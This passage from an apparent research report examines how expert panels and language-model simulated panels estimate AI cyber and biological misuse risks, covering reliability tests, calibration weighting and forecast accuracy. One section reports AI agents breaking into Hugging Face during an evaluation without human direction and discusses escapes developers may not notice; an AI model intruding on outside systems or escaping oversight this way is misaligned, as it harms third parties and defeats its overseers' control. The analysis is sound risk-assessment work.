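This does not prove that the groups would have disagreed without talking, because the pilot can't separate the effect of who was in each group from the effect of what its members said to each other. By the second task, each group had discussed the first. Before discussing the last task, one member of group B wrote that earlier discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network.

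Unclear questions may explain some of the gap. Participants asked how good the company's defences were, how much time the criminals had and how skilled they were with language models. The wording also didn't specify whether the model could solve a task once or every time, and the organisers noticed that experts were making different assumptions. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimates from one task to the next because the tasks came in order of difficulty. Randomising the order would have shown how much this mattered.

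Five experts are also too few to rule out chance as the reason the two groups' answers did not overlap. If the organisers had randomly assigned five people to groups of three and two, and nobody had influenced anyone else, all of one group's answers would have been higher than all of the other's one time in five. On the second task, seven experts answered and the groups again did not overlap, which would happen by chance about one time in 17. The pilot is good evidence that competent people can read the same documents and settle on very different numbers, but it cannot show how often that would happen.

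### How much disagreement to expect from luck

Even a perfect procedure would not make every panel agree, because each panel is only a sample of the people who could have served on it. Suppose that 60% of all qualified experts think a link belongs on the map, and that a panel of 12 includes a link if at least seven members want it. A randomly chosen panel will include this link about 66.5% of the time, so two such panels will disagree about it about 45% of the time (2 × 0.665 × 0.335).

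If 90% of experts support a link, two panels will disagree about it less than once in 500 times. Larger panels reduce disagreement about contested links, but slowly. Two 48-member panels using the same majority rule would still disagree almost one time in five about a link that 60% of experts support. Marking a link as contested is more honest than forcing a yes or no, and organisers should not assume that a second panel would repeat the first panel's narrow majority.

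### A test that organisers could afford

Two AI panels could answer all three questions about reliability in one exercise. The following design is a proposal. It combines the random allocation of the medical panels with the private ratings of the earlier methods, and tries to avoid the pilot's problems:

1. **Divide the experts by lot.** The organisers recruit 24 people, sort them by type of expertise and randomly assign half of each type to each panel. The panels must not discuss the exercise with each other until the comparison is finished.
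2. **Freeze the briefing.** Both panels get the same scenario, definitions, evidence and rules, with a version number. If one panel asks what defences the hospital has, both get the answer in the same words.
3. **Compare the lists.** Each expert privately lists links. The organisers pool the lists within each panel and then record how many links the panels have in common. This has to happen before either panel sees a link that only the other proposed.
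4. **Rate one merged list.** The organisers combine the two lists, remove any sign of who proposed what, and give both panels the result in random order. Each expert rates every link privately.
5. **Discuss separately and rate again.** A different facilitator leads each panel, using the same script, so that nobody carries arguments from one meeting to the other.
6. **Repeat some questions.** About six weeks later, each expert rates ten of the links again without seeing their earlier answers or the other panel's results.
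7. **Compare before contact.** An analyst who attended neither meeting calculates the measures that the organisers chose in advance, including shared links, kappa and any difference in the final risk estimate.
8. **Bring the panels together.** Only now do the experts see each other's maps and try to explain the differences. The organisers keep the two original maps whatever the joint meeting decides.

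If the panels differ in their first private ratings, the difference comes from the experts themselves or from luck. If the gap appears only after the meetings, the discussions probably caused it. The repeated questions measure how much each expert's ratings change without any new argument, although some experts will remember their earlier answers and may repeat them.

The joint meeting should sort the remaining differences by cause. If the panels understood a link differently, the organisers can rewrite it and ask for new ratings. If one panel knew of an incident that the other did not, both panels can look at the evidence for it. But if they have the same evidence and weigh it differently, as the two groups in the pilot did, the organisers should report both results and calculate the risk separately for each.

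In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, teams in Singapore and London independently carried out the same failure analysis, then adjusted it together. London had decades of experience with home dialysis and Singapore was planning to start, so each team could notice things the other took for granted. Organisers might prefer panels this different if they want to find as many pathways as possible, but if they want to measure reliability, the panels should be as alike as possible.

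The main obstacle is recruiting enough experts. At the participation rates of SaferAI's pilot and its later cyber study, organisers would have to approach about 70 to 115 people to get 24. The time is easier to justify. If each expert spends five or six hours on one scenario with about a dozen links, the total is around 130 hours, and Westgard quotes an estimate of 96 hours for a single hospital failure analysis.

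A full quantified model, with 50 estimates from each expert, would take far longer to repeat, so the organisers could give the second panel only the two or three steps that add most to the uncertainty in the total. If that is still too much work, they could split one panel of 12 into two groups of six, though each group might then have only one person who knows how hospitals work.

Two panels provide only one comparison, and they could agree or disagree by chance. Three panels, as in the medical study, provide three comparisons and a better chance of noticing that one panel is unusual. The hardest test would be for another organisation to repeat the exercise from the published record alone, with its own facilitator and invitation list.

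## Does agreement among experts show that the pathways are right?

Even if another organisation repeated the exercise with its own experts and drew the same map, both maps could be wrong. Validity is the degree to which a result is true of the world, and agreement is evidence of validity only so far as the experts could have made different mistakes. Suppose all the experts' estimates have the same typical error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*. The average of *n* experts is then as accurate as the average of this many independent experts:

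*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 12 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.8. However many experts the organisers add, it never reaches 2.

### How experts come to share a mistake

Experts on ransomware learn from much the same incident reports. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop where 22 experts discussed flaws in such records. One is that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part, even when other sources confirm that it did. Twelve experts who rely on these databases could all underestimate what AI contributes, and a discussion among them would not reveal the error.

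Recruitment can have the same effect. Murray and colleagues call the nine experts in SaferAI's cyber study a convenience sample. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited some of the experts for its work on biological risk at workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who think AI adds little to that risk have less reason to attend those workshops, and a panel without such people will agree more easily.

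Experts can also all miss the same route to the harm. The panel then never rates the links in that route, so it records no disagreement about them.

### Giving more weight to experts who have been right

If organisers can't rely on agreement, they could test the experts. Roger Cooke, a Delft mathematician, developed the *classical model* for this purpose. The experts answer the questions that matter along with some *seed questions*, whose answers only the organisers know. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest value, nine between the lowest and middle values, nine between the middle and highest values, and one above the highest value.

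The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*))

*N* is the number of seed questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true answers that should fall in each of the expert's intervals (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05), *sᵢ* is the share that did, and χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. If the true answers to 20 questions fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 across the intervals, the expert scores 0.62. If they fall 5, 5, 5 and 5, the expert scores about 0.0001, because half the answers were outside ranges that should have missed only one in ten.

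A second score, for information, is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off. Information scores vary much less than calibration scores, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. One or two people often end up with most of the weight.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared these weights with a simple average in 33 studies. The weights did better in 32 of them, but this test used the same seed questions that had determined the weights. Clemen (2008) had already objected to this kind of test in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, and found no clear advantage for the weights when he tested them on questions he had held back. Cooke replied that holding back one question at a time is unfair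 to his method, because an expert who did badly on the held-back question gets more weight when the method is tested on it. Colson and Cooke then set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. The weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, on a score that multiplies calibration by information.

That is respectable evidence, but the weighted groups' advantage came from their narrower ranges. On the held-back questions, they were less well calibrated than the simple averages. A regulator who wants to know whether a risk could exceed a limit might reasonably prefer the wider ranges of the simple averages.

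For AI harms, the main difficulty is finding seed questions. Organisers of the hospital panel could ask what share of an insurer's ransomware claims last year came from victims with usable backups. This would test what the experts know about the baseline, but they also have to judge how AI changes it, and there are few known answers about that. Each step of the pathway would also need its own seed questions, because a question that tests the police investigator is useless for testing the model evaluator.

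### What one reviewer can establish

SaferAI's reviewer, who objected to all three false estimates among the twelve he received, was checking a model of ransomware attacks on a small company. These were the most likely values:

| Step | Original | False value | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | Also a little high |
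| Collecting data to steal | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. But they had warned the reviewer that the scenario might contain false values, and they don't report what he said about the other nine values. His three objections mean little if he criticised those too, but the result is impressive if he accepted all nine, since someone choosing three of the twelve at random would find the right three only once in 220 attempts. Two of his objections were mild, even though the false values were 35 and 20 points too high. A reviewer who hadn't been warned might have accepted those two values.

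The test compares the reviewer's opinion with the team's original estimates, which may be wrong. The team had marked the sources for all three original estimates as weak. One expert can show that an estimate is far from what a specialist would believe, but not that specialists are right. The reviewer also had no chance to notice a missing step, because the team changed only the numbers in the pathway, not its steps.

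A harder version would use several reviewers, give no warning, include small errors as well as large ones, remove a step from one pathway, and report the false alarms. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who receive a finished model will stay close to its numbers. They suggest having several experts build models separately and then reconcile them, which would cost more.

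### Forecasts about biology

Some judgments about AI and biological weapons can now be compared with facts. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then considered 13 possible advances in AI. If a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert put the risk at 1.5%.

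Most participants agreed that models would not reach that level until after 2030. According to the institute's summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier than they predicted.

This error concerns the pace of AI progress and leaves open whether a high score on the test makes an epidemic five times as likely. A later randomised trial provides evidence about the next link, from a model's knowledge to a novice's success in the laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial and published it in February 2026. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main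 outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in research.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report 77 people's predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
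|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30), median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17), median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents, median forecast | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Respondents had expected language models to more than double the success rate. The virologists were furthest off, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is for beginners. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. Still, the result gives organisers a reason to put some skilled forecasters on a panel alongside the specialists.

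In one survey, the experts expected models to pass the test later than they did, and in the other they overestimated how much models would help in the laboratory. In a pathway that contains both links, these errors would push the final estimate in opposite directions. A panel could therefore get both links wrong and still reach a sensible total, and checking the total would not reveal the errors.

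The trial does not show that language models are useless to an attacker. The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people and four among 77. This result rules out the 27% that respondents expected, but with so few successes it does not rule out a doubling of the success rate. The trial also tested beginners, using models that newer ones have since surpassed, and it provides no evidence about trained biologists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models enabled people with limited training to match or exceed experts on biology tasks done at a computer. The two results are compatible if the remaining obstacle is manual skill. In that case, a pathway should have separate steps for planning the work and carrying it out.

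The forecasts also raise doubts about conditional estimates. Parry and colleagues surveyed their respondents after o3 had matched the virologists. If the earlier panel's 1.5% had reflected a settled belief about that event, the later group should have given a similar figure. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak was broader and also included $1 trillion in damage. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different.

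A second oddity appears in the first study, where the median expert gave 1.25% for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza. This is lower than the estimate for a world where a model has done well on a test, even though the influenza world is much closer to an epidemic. The gap may be noise, but organisers should look for such reversals and ask the experts about them before using the numbers. A company that plans to act when a model reaches a certain score depends on this kind of estimate.

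Parry and colleagues also tried something close to Cooke's idea by ranking respondents on 12 questions with known outcomes and looking at the best fifth, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the risk of an outbreak was 0.18%, against 0.3% for all respondents. The difference is small compared with the spread of opinion, since the middle half of all estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Being right about novices in a laboratory is also only weak evidence that someone is right about epidemics, which depend on attackers' motives and public health as well.

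### What discussion leaves unresolved

The institute had earlier asked whether a long discussion could settle a much larger disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants expected the answer to one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap.

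In the biology surveys, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again three months after the first survey, when they knew the outcome of the trial. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the estimates were much closer together. But the respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, so some may have adjusted their estimates to be closer to the group's rather than in response to the trial. Organisers could separate the two effects by showing half the experts only the new result and the other half both the result and the group's forecasts.

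Experts' predictions can vary less than the result itself could vary by chance. For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the middle half of respondents predicted that between 6% and 7.5% of the group with language models would succeed. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, a trial of that size could easily produce a result of 4% or 10% by chance. A reader could mistake the respondents' agreement about the most likely result for confidence that the actual result will be close to it.

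Discussion helps most with misunderstandings, such as the one about supervision in the hospital example, and least with disputes like the one in SaferAI's pilot, where both groups had the same facts.

### An attack without an attacker

All nine of SaferAI's cyber scenarios begin with a human attacker. In July 2026, seven months after SaferAI published them, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation with no human attacker directing them. None of the scenarios describes such an event.

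Murray and colleagues report that experts suggested entirely new combinations, such as an AI agent using an AI worm to attack autonomous vehicles. The team acknowledges that its selection favoured historically common scenarios, but argues that this might be justified because novel ones were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months.

The incident refutes one assumption a reader might take from the set, that a serious intrusion needs a person who wants it. It also shows that a rule favouring past attacks can exclude a route that is about to matter. The rule is least reliable where AI is changing fastest, because the attacks it relies on happened when models could do less.

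The incident does not refute the claim about the share of the risk. SaferAI measures risk as expected economic damage, and the team cites an estimate that cybercrime costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so one entirely new break-in could add little to the total. SaferAI gave no probability for such an event, so nobody can score the judgment as a forecast. An expert who had put the chance at 1% over the year should now doubt the reasoning behind that figure, while one who had said 30% has little reason to. The incident also does not show that the estimates for ransomware or phishing are wrong.

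SaferAI can also say that it set out to model misuse, which requires someone to misuse the model. This is a fair defence of the study, but not of a safety assessment that relies on it alone. Under the EU's Code of Practice, an agent that attacks another company without being told to could be classed as a cyber offence risk or a loss of control risk. If a provider convenes a separate panel for each risk, each panel may leave the case to the other.

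The problem extends beyond SaferAI. Jackson and colleagues observe that established frameworks for cyber risk, including MITRE ATT&CK, assume human attackers and do not account for AI systems that act on their own. Participants in their workshop suggested that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover only some of the scenarios. A lower bound can still help compare safeguards, but it can't show that a model is safe enough to release. There is also no objective test for whether a set of scenarios is complete.

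Jackson and colleagues hope that using several risk models with different assumptions will help, since confidence should rise when their results converge. This is right if the models differ on the assumption that is mistaken. Ten models that all begin with a human attacker would all miss the July incident. Murray and colleagues make the same point about comparing methods, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

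### Correcting a written pathway

The best defense of written pathways is that people can at least see what to correct. SaferAI published its scenarios, so anyone can see that all nine assume a human attacker and can propose a tenth without one. If a company had relied on an expert's general impression that cyber risk was moderate, nobody could say which assumption the incident had contradicted.

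Like other pathways that begin with a propensity, the new scenario could start from the number of opportunities and the share of them that the model takes. Developers could count the evaluations and other tasks in which their agents can reach outside systems. The share in which the agents break out is much harder to estimate, because a developer may not notice every escape.

The organisers could also estimate what their list leaves out. Risk models often include a *leak* term for all the causes that the model does not describe. If two independent routes succeed with probabilities of 20% and 30%, the chance that at least one succeeds is 44%. A leak of 10% raises that to nearly 50%. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that such a term is important but set it to zero for simplicity. Zero is almost certainly too low, although any positive value would also be partly a guess.

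Incident records could improve that guess. If reviewers tried to match each new incident to a listed scenario and failed for 3 out of 40, they would know the list misses a noticeable share of events. This check counts small and large incidents equally, so reviewers would learn little from it about rare disasters.

Revision would also have to be regular. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that revising on a fixed calendar is not enough. The July break-in meets at least two of the triggers they suggested: a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. To notice such events in time, someone has to keep comparing the assumptions behind each estimate with incident reports and records of how people use the models. AI companies hold much of that information, and the participants feared that risk modelling has too few resources to keep up.

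Whoever maintains the pathway also needs to decide in advance what would count against it. Otherwise, they can respond to every surprise by adjusting one number, and no result will ever show that the model is wrong. SaferAI's plan to publish predictions before uplift studies begin would help, and Jackson and colleagues propose comparing a trial's results with the risk model's estimates before adding those results to the model. After the biology trial, a panel that had predicted 27% would have to keep that figure on record, explain why the result was 5.2%, and say which later steps relied on the same reasoning.

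## Can language models stand in for the panel?

Regular revision takes a lot of expert time if every revision needs a panel. The nine scenarios in SaferAI's cyber study each required up to a month of part-time work. Covering all nine could have occupied the same experts for nine months, and some of the estimates would have been out of date by the end, so the team used language models for eight of the scenarios.

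### SaferAI's simulated panel

Murray and colleagues describe a procedure that imitates the human one up to the first round of estimates:

1. **Analyse the task.** The language model receives the description of a benchmark task and the time the fastest human team needed. It lists the skills an AI system would need to solve the task and how such a system could help an attacker. Many benchmark descriptions are only a sentence or a paragraph long, so they give little idea of what the task demands.
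2. **Estimate in three phases.** The prompt asks for a plausible range, then for a check for too much or too little confidence, and then for a comparison of the result with what happens in real attacks.
3. **Repeat for five profiles.** Each profile describes an invented security specialist. One is a "red team operator" who has led practice attacks on large companies and cares about stealth. The team sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, to 1.0 so that the answers vary.
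4. **Average.** The result is the arithmetic mean of the five estimates.

The team tested the procedure before using it widely. The estimates rose with task difficulty, and they moved in the expected direction when the team made the attackers more skilled or the defenders better prepared. Some AI systems have scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, so the team also checked whether the uplift estimated from one score matched the uplift estimated from the other. The two estimates in each pair were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This agreement is informative only because the estimates also changed with difficulty, since a procedure that always produced the same estimate would pass the check perfectly.

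For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a single round, because a second round had not noticeably improved the estimates in early trials. They could compare the simulated experts with the nine human ones on ransomware attacks against small companies. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per attack were all 70% lower, the total would be 97% lower. In the actual results, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one. The team thinks the simulated totals may be systematically too low, but this assumes the nine humans were closer to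 the truth.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another than the humans did, and some of their answers were inconsistent. For certain factors, they gave a lower estimate for an AI system that could solve a harder task than for one that could solve only an easier task, even though the prompt stated that the more capable system could solve the easier tasks too. The humans saw all five tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give steadily rising numbers, so their more consistent answers are not necessarily better.

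### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) simulated the feedback as well. Five profiles answer separately and give reasons. A language model acting as mediator summarises the answers and arguments without attributing them. Each profile then answers again, and the result is the mean of the final answers. The first version appeared in February 2026, and a revised version adds more comparisons with human studies.

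Nobody knows the true chance that a future attack will succeed, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the method on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark, gave the panel the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked for the missing number. They did this for every score on three benchmarks, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The correlations between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.87 to 0.95, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

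Lorenz and Fritz then removed the names and descriptions of the agents and benchmarks to see whether the panels had been using them. On Cybench, the correlation fell from above 0.85 to around zero or below. On BountyBench, it fell only from above 0.92 to about 0.82, because that benchmark has three scores for each agent and their pattern is enough for a good guess. They also checked whether the models had memorised the results. From memory alone, the models were off by 13 to 19 points on average on the Cybench scores, compared with less than 5 points when the panel had the evidence.

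These are careful tests, but their questions are much easier than those in a risk pathway. In one rationale, GPT-4o ranks below two Claude models and above o3-mini, so its score is probably about 30%. That estimate requires knowing how AI models rank. Estimating how often a ransomware gang could turn such a model's help into a break-in requires inferring across the inference gap, where there are no known answers to interpolate between.

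### Matching experts who disagree

The comparisons with human panels are closer to the intended use. In SaferAI's pilot, the averages of the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points across the five tasks. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of group A, the more worried group, by 5.0 points, and Opus 4.1's differed by 12.8 points. Lorenz and Fritz stress that GPT-5.1 was closer to group A than the two human groups were to each other.

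Matching one of two human groups is a weak standard. The two groups' answers differ by 16.6 points on average, so a panel whose answers always fall between theirs must be within 8.3 points of at least one group on average. SaferAI's simulated panel also matched one of two human groups, but apparently the other one, because the cyber report likens the simulated experts to the more conservative humans. Both teams can report a match with human experts even though those experts disagreed with each other.

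On the cyber study's questions, the panels of Lorenz and Fritz stayed close to the human medians for probabilities but not for counts. These are the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task:

| | Baseline | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
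| Attempts per year (product) | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Opus 4.1's total is almost 19 times GPT-5.1's and far above the human figure, though multiplying medians gives only a rough total. By contrast, SaferAI's estimator, another Claude model, tended to give lower estimates of quantities than the humans did. The written reasons do not help a reviewer choose between the two panels, because the same limits on growth, such as police action and a saturated market, appear in both panels' reasons even though their numbers are very different.

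Lorenz and Fritz also repeated a 2019 study in which 22 specialists estimated how much the ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, the nearest date, both simulated panels gave a median of about 65 mm under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. That gap is hard to reconcile with Lorenz and Fritz's description of the panels as tracking the humans at near-term dates. The original study was also old enough to have been in both models' training data.

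### Five profiles, one model

Language model panels are quick and cheap to run, though. Repeating the cyber study took about 11 minutes with either model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1. Organisers could run such a panel a hundred times, which would seem to show whether a second panel would reach the same result.

However, repeated runs of one model share its training and its errors. Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the profiles matter compared with the model behind them:

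| Average difference per task | First round | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different profiles, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same profile, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

Within a single model, the panel's final answers look nearly unanimous, but switching to another model changes the answers almost nine times as much as switching profiles does. If the errors of five profiles have a correlation of 0.9, the average of their answers is about as accurate as that of 1.1 independent experts. Lorenz and Fritz advise judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models.

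Feedback can also move a simulated expert away from the intended answer. In the cyber study, the experts' worksheet gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The human experts estimated the amount paid when a victim pays, as the organisers intended. In each simulated panel, four of the five profiles instead multiplied the two figures and started from about $165,000. In the Opus 4.1 panel, the remaining profile started at $575,000 and dropped to $275,000 after the feedback, commenting "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." The corresponding GPT-5.1 profile kept its answer. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every profile on both models started within 6% of $550,000. The original question asked for the average over all successful attacks, which arguably supports the lower figure, so its wording contributed to the error at least as much as the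 models did.

A simulated panel can be repeated only with the same prompts, settings and model version, so the record should include all three. Even with that record, nobody could repeat the run if the developer withdrew the model. Organisers could avoid this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. In the hidden-score tests, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1.

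SaferAI's study also has a possible conflict of interest. It used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the estimator and treated the same model's Cybench score as the state of the art. There is no sign that this distorted the results, but a safety panel should not rely on estimates from the model it is assessing, especially for a pathway that involves deception.

### Proposing the pathway

All of these simulated experts received a finished list of factors to estimate. A model that estimates the listed factors well may still be poor at noticing that one is missing.

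*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could propose consequences themselves. It used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method in which participants put a new technology in the centre, write its direct consequences around it, and then add the consequences of those. Agents built on language models ran this process 30 times for each of four uses of AI: a chatbot companion, an AI toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and a death-ordering app that is only a concept. In one chain of consequences, families talk to the griefbot every day, relatives sue each other over its misuse, and the courts become overloaded.

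The agents produced 86 to 110 consequences for each use. The researchers classified and filtered these, merged duplicates, and ended up with 103 systemic risks. "Systemic" here means having wide-reaching and possibly cascading effects on society, a much broader meaning than in the EU's Code.

For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople used the same method, and some of them could ask for AI suggestions. They named 13 to 33 risks per use, of which as few as 24% were systemic. The experts' risks were typically less systemic than the agents', but raters thought them more likely. The laypeople raised more emotionally charged concerns.

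Part of this difference may come from the study's design. The researchers filtered the agents' output before anyone rated it. Different people also rated the two lists, with 170 experts judging the agents' 103 risks and another 120 judging 89 from humans. Only seven senior specialists rated risks from both sources.

The same seven people also reviewed the 85 risks the agents had listed for the three least mature uses and added 19 that the agents had missed in 90 runs. Fröhling and colleagues conclude that agents should widen the search for risks and people should judge the results, which fits this evidence well.

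A face-to-face panel would still need five to seven days to judge 103 suggestions at the pace Hemming and colleagues recommend. The Futures Wheel starts from a use of AI, so a panel that wanted risk pathways would also have to ask which capability or propensity makes each step possible.

### Where a simulated panel can help

The ransom question suggests that organisers could find ambiguous questions by running the questionnaire on several language models before the human experts see it. This would take little effort, though neither team set out to test it. If the models' answers to a question fall into two clusters, the question may have two meanings, and the organisers should reword it and see whether the clusters merge. They should also read the models' intermediate reasoning where the provider makes it available, because Opus 4.1's $165,000 figure appeared there but not in its written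 reasons.

Agents can also search for missing links once the experts have made their own lists. To test the agents, the organisers could first delete a few well-established links from a map and count how many the agents restore. The experts would then rate the agents' suggestions without knowing their source, and the organisers would record how many they accepted. The map could still be incomplete even if the agents found nothing new.

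The organisers could also use language models to check which assumptions matter, by changing one fact in the briefing, such as how often the hospital tests its backups, and seeing which estimates change. They would need to repeat the original run several times, on at least two models from different developers, to learn how much the answers vary with the same briefing. They should also try changes whose effect is easy to predict, because if better backups raise the estimated damage, the other results deserve little trust.

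*Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, by Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, proposes similar checks on whether the answers in simulated opinion surveys are logically consistent and fit what stakeholders expect. None of the nine language models they tried on a task related to content moderation passed the full assessment. SaferAI's estimator would fail a consistency check wherever its estimates fell as the AI system became more capable.

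The organisers can also rerun a model panel when new evidence arrives. Lorenz and Fritz added post-2018 ice measurements to the briefing for the sea-level study, and GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11 to 28%. They do not claim that a drop of this size is right. A large change after an update is a reason to ask human experts about that estimate again, but the model's new estimate should not automatically replace theirs.

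Having language models draft the estimates for people to review would save the most, but it is also the riskiest use because the drafts may anchor the reviewers. SaferAI had one cybersecurity expert check all the simulated uplift values for implausible ones, which would catch absurd numbers but probably not a consistent bias. A better check is for several experts to estimate a random sample of the steps before they see the drafts. If their estimates differ widely from the drafts for one type of question, the experts should estimate all questions of that type themselves.

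On present evidence, language models' draft estimates may be good enough for probabilities but not for quantities. In SaferAI's ransomware model, the quantities are the number of groups, the attempts per group, the ransom and the recovery costs. With five benchmark tasks for each quantity, human experts would still have to make 20 of the 50 estimates from scratch.
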